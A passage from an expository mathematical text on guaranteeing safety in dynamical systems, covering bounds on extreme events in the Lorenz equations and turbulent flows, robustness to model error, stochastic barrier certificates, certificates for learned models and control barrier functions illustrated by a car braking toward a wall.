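The bounds on averages help a little more. By Markov's inequality, if Φ is never negative and its average is at most U, then Φ can exceed c for at most a fraction U/c of the time. Otherwise, the time spent above c would be enough to push the average above U. The table applies this to powers of z, using the earlier bounds on ⟨z⟩ and ⟨z⁴⟩ and two more from Goluskin, who proved the bound on ⟨z³⟩.

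| Quantity | Upper bound on its average | Largest possible share of time with z > 60 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 27 | 45% |
| z² | 729 | 20% |
| z³ | 19,683 | 9.1% |
| z⁴ | 592,828 | 4.6% |

Higher powers would reduce the share further, but no single power reduces it to zero. Even a share of zero would not rule out damage. If z rose above 60 for one time unit in the first thousand, one in the next ten thousand, one in the next hundred thousand and so on, the long-run share of time it spent above 60 would be zero, but the damage would recur forever.

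In fact z cannot stay above 60 for long or return there, as the cylinder around the line y = 0, z = 28 proves. Let W = y² + (z − 28)². The earlier calculation gives dW/dt ≤ −2(W − 836). In the ball of radius 40, W is at most 50² = 2,500, and z is below 60 whenever W is below 32² = 1,024. Integrating the inequality shows that W falls below 1,024 within

½ ln( (2,500 − 836)/(1,024 − 836) ) ≈ 1.1 time units.

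So z can exceed 60 only during the first 1.1 time units after a trajectory enters the ball.

### How bursts arise

Many systems that burst have a quiet region that attracts trajectories in some places and repels them in others. Farazmand and Sapsis use the example

ε dx/dt = y − x² − x³, dy/dt = z − x, dz/dt = −ν − ax − by − cz,

with ε = 0.001 and the other letters fixed numbers. Because ε is small, x changes very fast unless y is close to x² + x³, so the state spends most of its time near the surface y = x² + x³. This surface attracts trajectories where x is above 0 or below −2/3, and repels them in between. A trajectory that slides over the edge at x = 0 jumps almost at once to x ≈ −1. It then drifts along the surface to the other edge, at x = −2/3, and jumps to about 1/3. With these parameters the bursts recur regularly. In a model of two coupled nerve cells, Farazmand and Sapsis show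 bursts that arrive chaotically.

Coupled chaotic systems can also burst when they lose synchrony. Nag Chowdhury and colleagues explain that two such systems may stay synchronised for long periods, with almost no difference between them. At some states the synchrony is unstable, and a little noise or a slight mismatch between the systems then produces a large difference before they synchronise again. This behaviour is called on-off intermittency. In Pomeau–Manneville intermittency, long stretches of nearly regular oscillation alternate with irregular bursts.

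*Routes to extreme events in dynamical systems* (2020) finds that the most common route to extreme events is an interior crisis. As a parameter changes, the attractor collides with an unstable periodic orbit and suddenly widens. Just past the threshold, the trajectory stays near the old attractor for long periods and intermittently bursts into the new region, according to *Burst Mechanisms in Hydrodynamics*.

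The map x → ax(1 − x) has an interior crisis at a ≈ 3.8568. Just below this value, the attractor lies in three narrow bands, from 0.133 to 0.174, from 0.445 to 0.555 and from 0.953 to 0.964. Just above it, the state occasionally leaves the bands and moves over the whole range from 0.133 to 0.964. The interval from 0 to 1 is invariant both before and after the crisis, so knowing that it is invariant does not help detect the change. Observation may also take a long time to reveal the change, because the typical time between excursions scales as the inverse square root of the distance above the threshold. At a hundredth of the distance, this time is ten times longer. *Intermittent large deviation of chaotic trajectory in Ikeda map* (2019) describes the same kind of expansion in a laser model, where the burst heights have a long-tailed distribution.

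### Dissipation bursts in a two-dimensional flow

*A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2017) studies Kolmogorov flow, the flow of a two-dimensional fluid in a periodic square of side 2π, driven by the force sin(4y) in the x direction. At a Reynolds number of 40, the flow is chaotic. Its rate of energy dissipation per unit area, D, averages 0.117 but occasionally surges. The paper counts values of D above 0.194, two standard deviations above the mean, as extreme.

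The absorbing set for two-dimensional flow is far too large to exclude these bursts. With these values, the earlier bound on the velocity gradient only limits D to about 20 in the long run. No bound that holds for all trajectories can be lower than 1.25, because the steady flow u = 2.5 sin(4y), although unstable, is an exact solution with D = 1.25. Such a bound therefore cannot exclude a burst to 0.194.

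To find the cause of the bursts, Farazmand and Sapsis searched among states with average dissipation for the one in which the force's power input grows fastest. This state consists mainly of one large wave that completes one cycle across the square in the x direction. In simulations, the large wave loses energy to the wave that the force drives just before a burst. The power input then rises, followed by a rise in dissipation.

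The amplitude of the large wave is therefore a precursor, a measurable sign of a coming event. When it is above 0.5, a burst between 1 and 2 time units later is very unlikely. At 0.4 the chance is 50%, and below 0.3 a burst is nearly certain. Farazmand and Sapsis tested this on nearly 100,000 predictions.

| Start of the forecast period | Bursts correctly predicted | Bursts missed | False alarms | Share of bursts predicted |
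|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time unit ahead | 5.6% | 0.26% | 0.85% | 95.6% |
| 2 time units ahead | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 82% |

The three middle columns are percentages of all predictions. At the shorter lead time, about one alarm in eight was false. Doubling the lead time raised the share of missed bursts from about 4% to 18%.

The cause of the surges in power input is not entirely settled. *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events* (2026) attributes them to moments when the velocity aligns with the force. Farazmand and Sapsis had earlier tested this by separating the driven wave's phase from its amplitude. The phase was always close to alignment and, if anything, moved away from it during bursts, while the amplitude grew. Their explanation therefore seems better supported, at least if "alignment" refers to phase.

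Some bursts are much easier to forecast than others. In *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a generative model on simulations of the same type of flow at a Reynolds number of 100. For each of 211 extreme events, they found the longest lead time at which the model's forecasts beat the long-run statistics. This limit was 1 to 2 Lyapunov times for most events and more than 4 for some. Erasing fine detail from the starting state barely changed the limits until the erased structures were about 0.3 of the square's width. The more predictable events tended to form around longer-lived groups of vortices.

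### Bounding the peak directly

Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2020), in *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, give a method for bounding the highest value of Φ on trajectories from a chosen set of starts, over a finite or infinite time. It needs an auxiliary function V(t, x) that satisfies two inequalities at every relevant time and state:

∂V/∂t + f·∇V ≤ 0 and Φ ≤ V.

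The first means that V never increases along a trajectory. Together they give

Φ(x(t)) ≤ V(t, x(t)) ≤ V(0, x(0)),

so the largest value of V over the starting set is a bound on Φ at all later times. In the bounds on averages, V could rise and fall as long as it stayed bounded, but here a single rise would break the chain. The search for the best V is again convex, and for polynomial equations the sum-of-squares method can carry it out.

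One of their examples has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and equations that change with time. No trajectory ever moves further from the origin, but x₁ can grow for a while before it decays. The task is to bound the peak of x₁ from the start (0, 1). Take

V = ½(1 + x₁² + x₂²).

V never increases, because the distance from the origin never increases. V is also always at least x₁, because V − x₁ = ½((x₁ − 1)² + x₂²), which is never negative. Since V starts at 1, x₁ can never exceed 1. The true peak of x₁ is 0.3006, and polynomials of higher degree give bounds much closer to it. The last column of the table covers trajectories that start anywhere on the circle of radius 1 around (−¾, 0).

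| Degree of V | Bound on x₁ from (0, 1) | Bound on x₁ from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.41381 | 0.80537 |
| 6 | 0.30057 | 0.49808 |
| 8 | 0.30056 | 0.49314 |
| Peak found by simulation | 0.30056 | 0.49314 |

Simulation alone can underestimate the peak. When Fantuzzi and Goluskin used a standard optimizer to search the circle for the starting point that leads to the highest peak, one initial guess led to the true peak of 0.493 and another to a local maximum of only 0.25. A search among trajectories gives a lower bound on the peak and V gives an upper bound, so the peak is known when the two agree.

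As with averages, a good V also shows where extreme trajectories must go. In another example, if a trajectory's peak comes within 0.002 of the bound, V can fall by at most 0.002 before the peak. The trajectory can therefore spend at most a quarter of a time unit before its peak in places where V falls at a rate of 0.008 per time unit or faster. The remaining region, where V falls more slowly, is a natural place to look for precursors.

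### When the best bound equals the true peak

Fantuzzi and Goluskin use an earlier theorem from control theory to show that, over a finite time, the bounds can be made arbitrarily close to the true peak. This result requires the starting set and the region containing the trajectories to be closed and bounded. Solutions must also be unique and continue slightly beyond the final time, including those that start just outside the region.

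Over an infinite time this can fail, as it does for

dx/dt = x² − x³ and Φ = 4x(1 − x).

A trajectory that starts between −1 and 0 approaches 0 from below, so Φ never exceeds 0. But a trajectory that starts at any small positive x eventually passes ½, where Φ = 1. If V must satisfy the inequalities for all x between −1 and 1, it must be at least 1 at each of these positive starting points, and by continuity at 0 too. The best bound is then 1, although the true peak is 0. Imposing the inequalities only from −1 to 0 gives the correct bound of 0, because V = 0 then satisfies them.

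A trajectory starting at x = 0.001 takes about 1,005 time units to reach ½, and one starting closer to 0 takes longer. Within any fixed finite time, trajectories that start close enough to 0 do not reach ½, which is why the theorem holds for finite times. The looser bound may be more useful in practice, because someone who can measure x only to within 0.001 cannot tell a safe start at 0 from one that leads to the peak.

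Searching for V takes a lot of computation in high-dimensional systems. For a 16-variable approximation of the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional relative of the Navier–Stokes equations, a V of degree 4 took about a minute and one of degree 6 took 16 hours. The degree-6 bounds were within 9% of the highest peaks found by simulation. For the full Burgers equation, the proved bound on the peak of the squared velocity gradient grows like the cube of its starting value, while numerical evidence suggests that the peak itself grows like the power 3/2. A hundredfold increase in the starting value raises the bound a millionfold but the apparent peak only a thousandfold.

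Solvers can also accept a false certificate. Fantuzzi and Goluskin searched for a time-independent polynomial V of degree 22 for an oscillator that settles into a repeating cycle. Such a V can never increase and must return to the same value after each turn, so it would have to be constant on the cycle. No suitable polynomial is constant on this cycle, yet a high-precision solver reported success and returned a bound of 0.957. The bound was correct, since the true peak is 0.890, but the certificate did not prove it.

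### Estimating the probability of an extreme event

When the best available bound is too high to be useful, the probability of an extreme event may still be small enough to accept. Direct simulation is a slow way to estimate that probability. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring per season, estimating that chance with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million simulated seasons.

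Rare-event sampling concentrates computation on dangerous runs. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to start many simulations, keep those most likely to become extreme, replace the others with slightly perturbed copies of these, and repeat. Each copy carries a reduced statistical weight so that favouring the dangerous runs does not bias the estimate. If the best 100 of 1,000 runs are kept and each becomes ten copies, each copy counts for a tenth as much as an original run. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the ideal case, where the runs are independent, estimating that probability with a 10% error takes about 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all.

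Copying promising runs works well for a hot summer, because the heat builds up over months and the temperature so far shows which runs to copy. According to *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025), such seasonal extremes leave time for several rounds of copying. A sudden downpour is harder because copies started too late have no time to diverge from one another, while starting too early loses whatever made the original run promising. *Boosting Ensembles* puts the best lead time at roughly how long small differences take to grow to three-eighths of their final size.

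Extreme value theory extrapolates from a record of observations. If the values are independent and come from one distribution, their suitably rescaled maximum can approach only three types of distribution as the record grows. We can therefore estimate the chance of reaching a level not yet observed. Values from a chaotic system are not independent, and Farazmand and Sapsis note that recent work has focused on relaxing the assumption of independence.

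### Choosing between bounds, probabilities and warnings

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | A level that no trajectory from the chosen starts exceeds | The level may be too high to be useful |
| Rare-event sampling | The probability of exceeding a level, with a statistical error | The sampled runs may miss an unusual route to the event |
| Precursor | A warning before an individual event | Missed events, false alarms and short notice |

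A worst-case bound is better than a probability when a single event would be unacceptable and the bound lies below the harmful level, as it does in the Lorenz equations if that level is z = 60. A probability is more useful to someone who can tolerate occasional events and must decide how much protection to buy, such as the designer of a flood barrier.

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. *Extreme Event Precursor Prediction in Turbulent Dynamical Systems via CNN-Augmented Recurrence Analysis* (2025) anticipated 157 of 169 bursts in Kolmogorov flow an average of 22.7 time units ahead, though the notice ranged from 0.57 to 31.3. In some systems, a controller can respond automatically. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (2019) shows that partial knowledge of the precursors is enough to predict and suppress the bursts in Kolmogorov flow.

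A drifting parameter can undermine all three methods. If the system passes through an interior crisis, probabilities estimated beforehand no longer apply, and a precursor learned from earlier bursts may miss bursts of the new kind. A worst-case bound remains valid only if its inequalities still hold at the new parameter value.

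## Guarantees under model error

Every proof so far concerns a set of equations, but no real system follows its equations exactly. Engineers measure coefficients imperfectly and omit small forces, and the surroundings add unforeseen disturbances. A certificate for the model can still hold for the real system if its margin exceeds the error at every relevant state.

### Input-to-state stability

Write the real system as dx/dt = f(x, u), where u(t) is an unknown input, such as a gust of wind or the error of a model, and x = 0 is a steady state when u = 0. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, calls the system input-to-state stable if every trajectory satisfies

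|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the largest size that u reaches. The function β describes a fading memory of the start. It is larger for more distant starts, but it falls to zero as time passes. The function γ, called the gain, increases from zero with the size of the disturbance. After a long time only the gain matters, so the eventual deviation depends on the disturbance and not on the start. For dx/dt = −x + u, the memory is |x(0)|e^(−t) and the gain is ‖u‖ itself.

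A linear system that is stable without an input always has this property, but a nonlinear one may not. Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, give the example

dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u.

A system that converges to zero when its model is exact can still diverge under a bounded error u. One example is dx/dt = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u. With u = 0, every trajectory converges to zero. With u = 1 and x(0) = 2, the solution is (3 − e^t)/(3 − 2e^t), which reaches infinity after 0.41 time units. Sontag's example dx/dt = −arctan x + u diverges more slowly. Its restoring term never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57) in size, so x grows without bound under a constant error of u = 2.

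The property also has a Lyapunov form. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable if and only if it has a smooth function V, zero at the steady state, positive elsewhere and growing without limit, such that

dV/dt ≤ −a(|x|) + b(|u|),

where a and b increase from zero without limit. V then falls whenever the state is far enough out for a(|x|) to exceed b(|u|).

### The disturbed Lorenz ball

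Add to the Lorenz equations an unknown disturbance, a vector of length at most δ that may vary with time. Let ρ be the distance from the centre (0, 0, 38), so that V = ρ². The disturbance does most harm when it points straight away from the centre, and the earlier inequality becomes

dV/dt ≤ −2V + 2R² + 2ρδ,

with R² = 1,540.3 as before. The right-hand side is negative whenever ρ exceeds

(δ + √(δ² + 6161))/2.

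The undisturbed radius was 39.2. For δ = 1 it becomes about 39.7, and for δ = 10 about 44.6.

A forecast is far more sensitive to model error than the absorbing ball is. Even if the initial state is known exactly, a steady disturbance of one millionth can produce a forecast error of 10 after about 18 time units, by the same rough argument as for an initial error. The same disturbance enlarges the ball by only half a millionth. With δ = 1 the forecast fails within about 3 time units, and with δ = 10 it fails sooner.

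At the standard parameters, the Lorenz system has no stable steady state to return to, so Sontag's definition does not apply as it stands. It does apply if distance from a set replaces distance from a point. Let D be the distance by which a state lies outside the undisturbed ball, with D = 0 inside. Dividing the inequality above by 2ρ leads to dD/dt ≤ −D + δ outside the ball, and therefore

D(t) ≤ D(0)e^(−t) + δ.

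The effect of the initial condition decays like e^(−t), and the gain is at most 1. The Lyapunov form also holds, because the rate of change of D² is at most −D² + δ².

### An error that grows with distance

A model's error usually depends on the state and is often largest where nobody has taken measurements. Dashkovskiy and colleagues cite a theorem that covers this case. A system is input-to-state stable if and only if it remains stable under every disturbance within some margin that grows without limit as |x| grows. In the Lorenz system, all trajectories still approach a ball of radius 55.5 if the error at every state is at most ρ/2, where ρ is the distance from the ball's centre.

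An error that grows like the square of the distance is different. Suppose the true second equation is

dy/dt = rx − y − xz + εy²,

where ε is small and positive, and start at x = z = 0 with a very large y. As long as the new term is at least twice as large as y + xz, which opposes it, dy/dt is at least ½εy², and y reaches infinity within 2/(εy(0)) time units. In that time x grows at most like the logarithm of y/y(0) and z like the square of that logarithm. Working through the constants shows that xz never catches up if y(0) is at least 17/ε². For ε = 0.001, a trajectory that starts at y = 17 million reaches infinity in less than 0.00012 time units.

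The guarantee still holds near the attractor. The new term adds at most 2ερ³ to dV/dt, so V decreases wherever ρ² > R² + ερ³. When ε is below about 0.0098, this inequality holds between an inner and an outer radius. A trajectory that starts inside the outer radius stays inside it and ends up in or near the ball defined by the inner radius.

| ε | Outer radius: starts inside stay bounded | Inner radius | Escape proved for x = z = 0 and y above |
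|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 39.3 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.001 | 998 | 40.1 | 17 million |
| 0.005 | 191 | 44.5 | 680,000 |

For starts between the outer radius and the escape threshold, neither argument settles what happens.

*Local stability guarantees for data-driven quadratically nonlinear models* (Peng, Kaptanoglu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result for models with linear and quadratic terms. If the quadratic terms slightly fail to conserve energy and the linear terms damp it strongly enough, a trapping region still exists. The proof covers only trajectories that start within a finite radius, which goes to infinity as the failure to conserve energy shrinks to zero.

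Data from normal operation would not reveal the danger. On the attractor of the original equations |y| is at most 28.9, so with ε = 0.001 the error there never exceeds 0.84. Someone who measured the error only on the attractor might take δ = 1 as a safe bound and conclude that every trajectory ends up within 39.7 of the centre. The error bound must hold at all states to justify a claim about all starting points, but only within 998 of the centre to justify a claim about starting points in that ball.

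### Missing variables, delays and feedback

Input-to-state stability treats the disturbance as a signal with a known maximum size. If the model omits a variable that reacts to the state, nobody knows that maximum in advance, because it depends on how far the state moves. Suppose that the model is dx/dt = −x, but the real system is

dx/dt = −x + w, dw/dt = −w + kx.

Each equation alone is input-to-state stable, with gain 1 for x and |k| for w. Let X and W be the largest sizes of x and w up to some moment. Then X ≤ |x(0)| + W and W ≤ |w(0)| + |k|X. If |k| is below 1, combining them gives

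X ≤ (|x(0)| + |w(0)|)/(1 − |k|),

so x stays bounded for ever. If k = 1.21, x and w typically grow like e^(0.1t), although the model predicts that x decays.

This is a simple case of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the product of the gains around a loop is below 1. George Zames proved the original version in 1966, and Sontag credits Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) with extending it to nonlinear gains. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With k = −4 the product is 4, yet the system is stable because w pushes against x. Sontag also shows that a chain of input-to-state stable systems, with influence running in only one direction, is itself input-to-state stable, however large the gains.

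The Lorenz ball has a gain of at most 1. Suppose its surroundings react to excursions of size D with a disturbance of at most δ₀ + κD. If κ is below 1, the eventual excursion is at most δ₀/(1 − κ). With δ₀ = 1 and κ = 0.9, feedback raises this bound from 1 to 10. If κ is 1 or more, this argument gives no bound.

If a state variable is not measured, the same measured state can have different velocities, and more measurements of the other variables do not fix this. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025), which certifies stability from samples, therefore assumes that the number of state variables is known.

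A delay is also a kind of feedback from outside the model. If the real system responds to its state τ time units ago, dx/dt = −x becomes dx/dt = −x(t − τ). The size of the error x(t) − x(t − τ) is at most τ times the recent maximum speed, which is at most the recent maximum of |x|. The gain of the error is therefore at most τ, so the small-gain argument proves stability for any delay below 1. The system is actually stable up to τ = π/2, and beyond that its oscillations grow without limit.

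### Noise without an upper limit

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no δ bounds it. Consider a state that changes in steps by the rule

x′ = x/2 + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and suppose that harm occurs when |x| reaches 10. From any safe state, the chance of reaching 10 at the next step is at least 10⁻²³. This is tiny, but it never falls to zero, so over an unlimited time the state is certain to leave the safe range. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore turns to the probability of leaving within a finite time.

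The proof again uses a function of the state. Let B be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 at every harmful state, and suppose that from any safe state its expected value rises by at most c per step. Then

P(harm within N steps) ≤ B(x(0)) + cN.

If c = 0, B is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never increases, and the bound holds for all time. *$k$-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses this condition to get a lower bound on the probability of safety. In the example above, c = 0 cannot give a useful bound because harm is certain to occur eventually.

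The bound depends strongly on the choice of B. From x(0) = 0, the function x²/100 gives c = 0.01, and the bound is uninformative after 100 steps. The function exp((x² − 100)/4) gives c of about 6 × 10⁻¹², so the chance of harm is at most about 6 in a million within a million steps and 0.6% within a billion.

Unbounded safe sets are also difficult to handle. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that several earlier conditions require bounded functions, which rules out all nonconstant polynomials. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) treats systems with both noise and an uncertain model, where the model gives a set of possible next states instead of one.

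### Certificates for learned dynamics

Many engineers now learn f from data, often with a neural network. One kind of proof then concerns only the learned model. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, train models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky and Navier–Stokes equations, together with an energy V that measures the weighted squared distance from a learned centre. After the network proposes the next state, a final layer moves it towards the centre if necessary, so that

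V(next) ≤ α max(V(now), c),

where α is slightly below 1. V therefore falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step until it is no greater than c, and it never exceeds c again. This prevents the runaway forecasts that unconstrained models can produce. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) had tested the idea on the Lorenz equations. Tang and colleagues also offer the region V ≤ c as an outer estimate of the real attractor, but the proof does not show that the real attractor lies inside it.

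Peng and colleagues learned Lorenz models from a single trajectory. With clean data, the model had a trapping radius of 103, and the proof covered starting points up to a distance of 1.8 million. The true system has no such limit, so it comes from tiny errors in the learned coefficients. With 25% noise in the data, 17 of 20 models had a proved trapping region, and with 50% noise, 10 of 20 did. A standard learning method without the stability terms produced no models with a proved trapping region at either noise level.

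A claim about the real system needs a bound on the difference between the true f and the learned model f̂. If this difference is at most e(x) at state x, then

dV/dt ≤ ∇V · f̂(x) + |∇V| e(x).

For the Lorenz ball, |∇V| is 2ρ and the last term is the 2ρδ found above. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train one network to represent V and another to control the system. A program then divides the region into boxes, bounds the right-hand side on each box and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive. The test accepts violations below a small tolerance. Wei and colleagues apply the method to six simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart and a robot arm. They stress that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound, and they leave finding that bound to others.

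One way to bound the error is to assume a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the velocity can change per unit of distance. A measurement at one state then limits the velocity at all nearby states. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) and *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (2026) both use this approach. L has to come from prior knowledge, because samples can't rule out a steep spike between them. The 2026 method also assumes that the system is safe in a small set around the steady state. The approach can require too many samples to be practical. In the Lorenz ball of radius 40, where L is about 50, a uniform grid would need more than 20 billion exact measurements to limit the error to 1 everywhere. Choosing the samples adaptively can reduce this number.

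Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates a function along with its uncertainty at each point, can handle noisy data. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization*, use it to obtain one error bound ē for the whole safe set. They stretch the coordinates so that the edge of the set lies at infinity, which means that a state that stays bounded in the new coordinates never leaves the set. Their controller keeps every trajectory within a radius M in these coordinates if

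v²/λ² + ē²/(2λμ) ≤ M²,

where v is the largest external command and λ and μ are controller gains. A larger μ makes the error matter less, but a second condition limits how large μ can be.

Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two systems with two variables each, an oscillator and a predator–prey model, using 1,500 noisy samples. For the oscillator, their settings allow an error of at most 0.02, which is under 1% of the uncontrolled system's speed at the centre of the safe set. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.8%. This probability reflects random variation in the data, so an unlucky sample could make the certificate wrong from the start. In 200 repetitions with new data, the error bounds never failed. However, the method needs a limit on how irregular the unknown function is, and they estimated that limit from the simulated equations, which a user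 with an unknown system would not have.

They also compared their controller with an earlier neural one. In simulation, the neural controller kept both test trajectories inside the safe set but violated its own stability conditions on about a third of the test samples. Their controller makes trajectories with the same input converge to one another, so it removes any chaos from the system.

Ordinary training gives weaker evidence, because it minimises an average error, while a certificate needs a bound on the largest error. A model that is exact except for an error of 100 on a millionth of the region has a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) includes a margin for the largest error in its inequality but acknowledges that it can only estimate this error empirically.

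Certificates for learned controllers also assume that learning has stopped. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) shows how to transfer a decrease condition from an approximate model to the true dynamics, but only for a fixed controller. A controller that keeps updating or exploring needs a separate proof.

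## Choosing actions that keep a system inside a set

In dx/dt = f(x, u), the input u can be an action that a driver, a pilot or a robot's software chooses, rather than a disturbance. The system then stays safe only if a suitable action always exists and the controller takes it.

### The braking car

A car drives straight towards a wall. Let s be its distance from the wall, v its speed and u its acceleration, so that

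ds/dt = −v, dv/dt = u.

The brakes can slow the car by at most a = 8 m/s², so u cannot be below −8.

An action may break no rule now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s obeys the obvious safety rule that s must be positive, but even with full braking it hits the wall 0.56 seconds later at 15.5 m/s.

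Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. Let

h = s − v²/(2a),

the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. By the chain rule, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). Full braking makes this zero, so a driver who starts with h ≥ 0 can keep it that way for ever. No action makes h increase while the car moves forward. A car with h < 0 is therefore certain to crash, because a car that has stopped in front of the wall has h = s ≥ 0.

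The car illustrates the difference between four kinds of set.

| Set | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable set | Its states break no rule at present | s ≥ 0 |
| Invariant set | No trajectory that starts inside ever leaves | h ≥ 0, if the car always brakes fully |
| Control-invariant set | Every state has at least one permitted action that keeps the system inside | All stopped cars, or h ≥ 0 |
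| Viability kernel | The largest control-invariant set within the acceptable set | h ≥ 0 |

The set h ≥ 0 is not invariant if the driver may choose any action, since a car that holds 20 m/s leaves the set when it is 25 metres from the wall. Aubin's distinction between viability and invariance applies here too, with the driver's choice in place of non-unique solutions.

The viability kernel is also the union of all control-invariant sets within the acceptable set, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains, so any one of them is a safe underestimate of the kernel. Aubin proves that if the kernel is empty and the acceptable set is closed and bounded, every trajectory leaves the acceptable set within some fixed time. For example, a train that must travel at 10 m/s or more on 100 metres of straight track runs out of track within 10 seconds. *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints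 and Target Objectives* (2021) applies the same definitions to epidemics, where intensive care units may have free beds today even though infections are growing too fast for any permitted measure to stop the units from filling.

### Barrier functions

Nagumo's condition restricts the driver only at the boundary, h = 0. A controller based on it alone could hold 20 m/s until exactly 25 metres from the wall and then brake with full force, and the slightest delay would cause a crash. A barrier function restricts the action earlier and more gradually. It is a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which every state has a permitted action with

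dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. Integrating the inequality then gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

For the car with γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v(1 + u/8) ≥ −h, or

u ≤ 8(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits.

| Distance from the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
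|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | +8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

In most vehicles and robots, the action u enters the equations linearly, as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The condition is then a linear inequality in u, ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α(h), which a computer can handle quickly.

### The safety filter

A safety filter takes an action proposed by a person, a planner or a neural network and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. If the proposal is p, the filter finds the permitted u that minimises |u − p|². With a single inequality and no limits on u, the solution has an explicit formula. Let b = ∇h·g(x), and let m be the amount by which p falls short of the condition. If m is zero or negative, the filter leaves p unchanged, and otherwise it adds mb/|b|² to p. For the car, the filter takes the lower of the proposed acceleration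 and the limit.

Suppose a cruise control is set to hold 20 m/s all the way to the wall. The filter does nothing until the car is 45 metres away. Then it brakes, gently at first and always at less than 8 m/s². From that point h shrinks like e^(−t), so the car slows almost to a stop in front of the wall and never reaches it.

The filter needs the current values of s and v and the action's effect on their rates of change. It does not need the cruise control's future proposals. The term v²/(2a) in h predicts the result of full braking, but a designer can derive it once in advance. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) generalise this by picking a backup manoeuvre and defining h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would have if it began the manoeuvre at x. When the margin is s and the manoeuvre is full braking, this gives h = s − v²/(2a).

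If a disturbance pushes the state out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise. The car cannot meet this requirement, because the set h ≥ 0 is already as large as it can be. A designer can leave room for recovery by computing h with a = 6 when the brakes can deliver 8. The boundary at 20 m/s then moves from 25 to 33.3 metres, and full braking raises h at a rate of v/3. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a somewhat larger set stays invariant under disturbances, much like the enlarged Lorenz ball.

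### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

Ames and colleagues trace the idea back to Nagumo. Several others later rediscovered his theorem, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, and viability theory extended it to systems with actions. In the 2000s, researchers introduced barrier certificates to verify finished systems. A barrier certificate is a function B that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing along a trajectory, so no trajectory from a permitted starting state can reach an unsafe state.

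Wieland and Allgöwer adapted this to systems with actions by requiring that, at every point of the safe set, some action achieve dh/dt ≥ 0. This condition is much stricter than necessary. Only full braking satisfies it for the moving car, so the driver would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the weaker condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Viability theory already contained the special case dh/dt ≥ −h. They also used functions such as 1/h, which become infinite at the edge of the safe set (hence the word "barrier"). The function h, which is zero at the edge, has the advantage of still being defined outside the set. If a safe set is closed and bounded, its edge is smooth in a suitable sense, and any well-behaved controller can keep the system inside, then h satisfies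 the weaker condition on that set.

### Short forecasts with a safe ending

Model predictive control uses only short forecasts. The controller plans a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

A controller with a short planning horizon can let the system reach a state from which it can no longer be kept inside the set. Suppose the car is 21 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the controller plans one second ahead. Holding the speed looks acceptable, because the car will still be a metre from the wall at the end of the plan. But the car already needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

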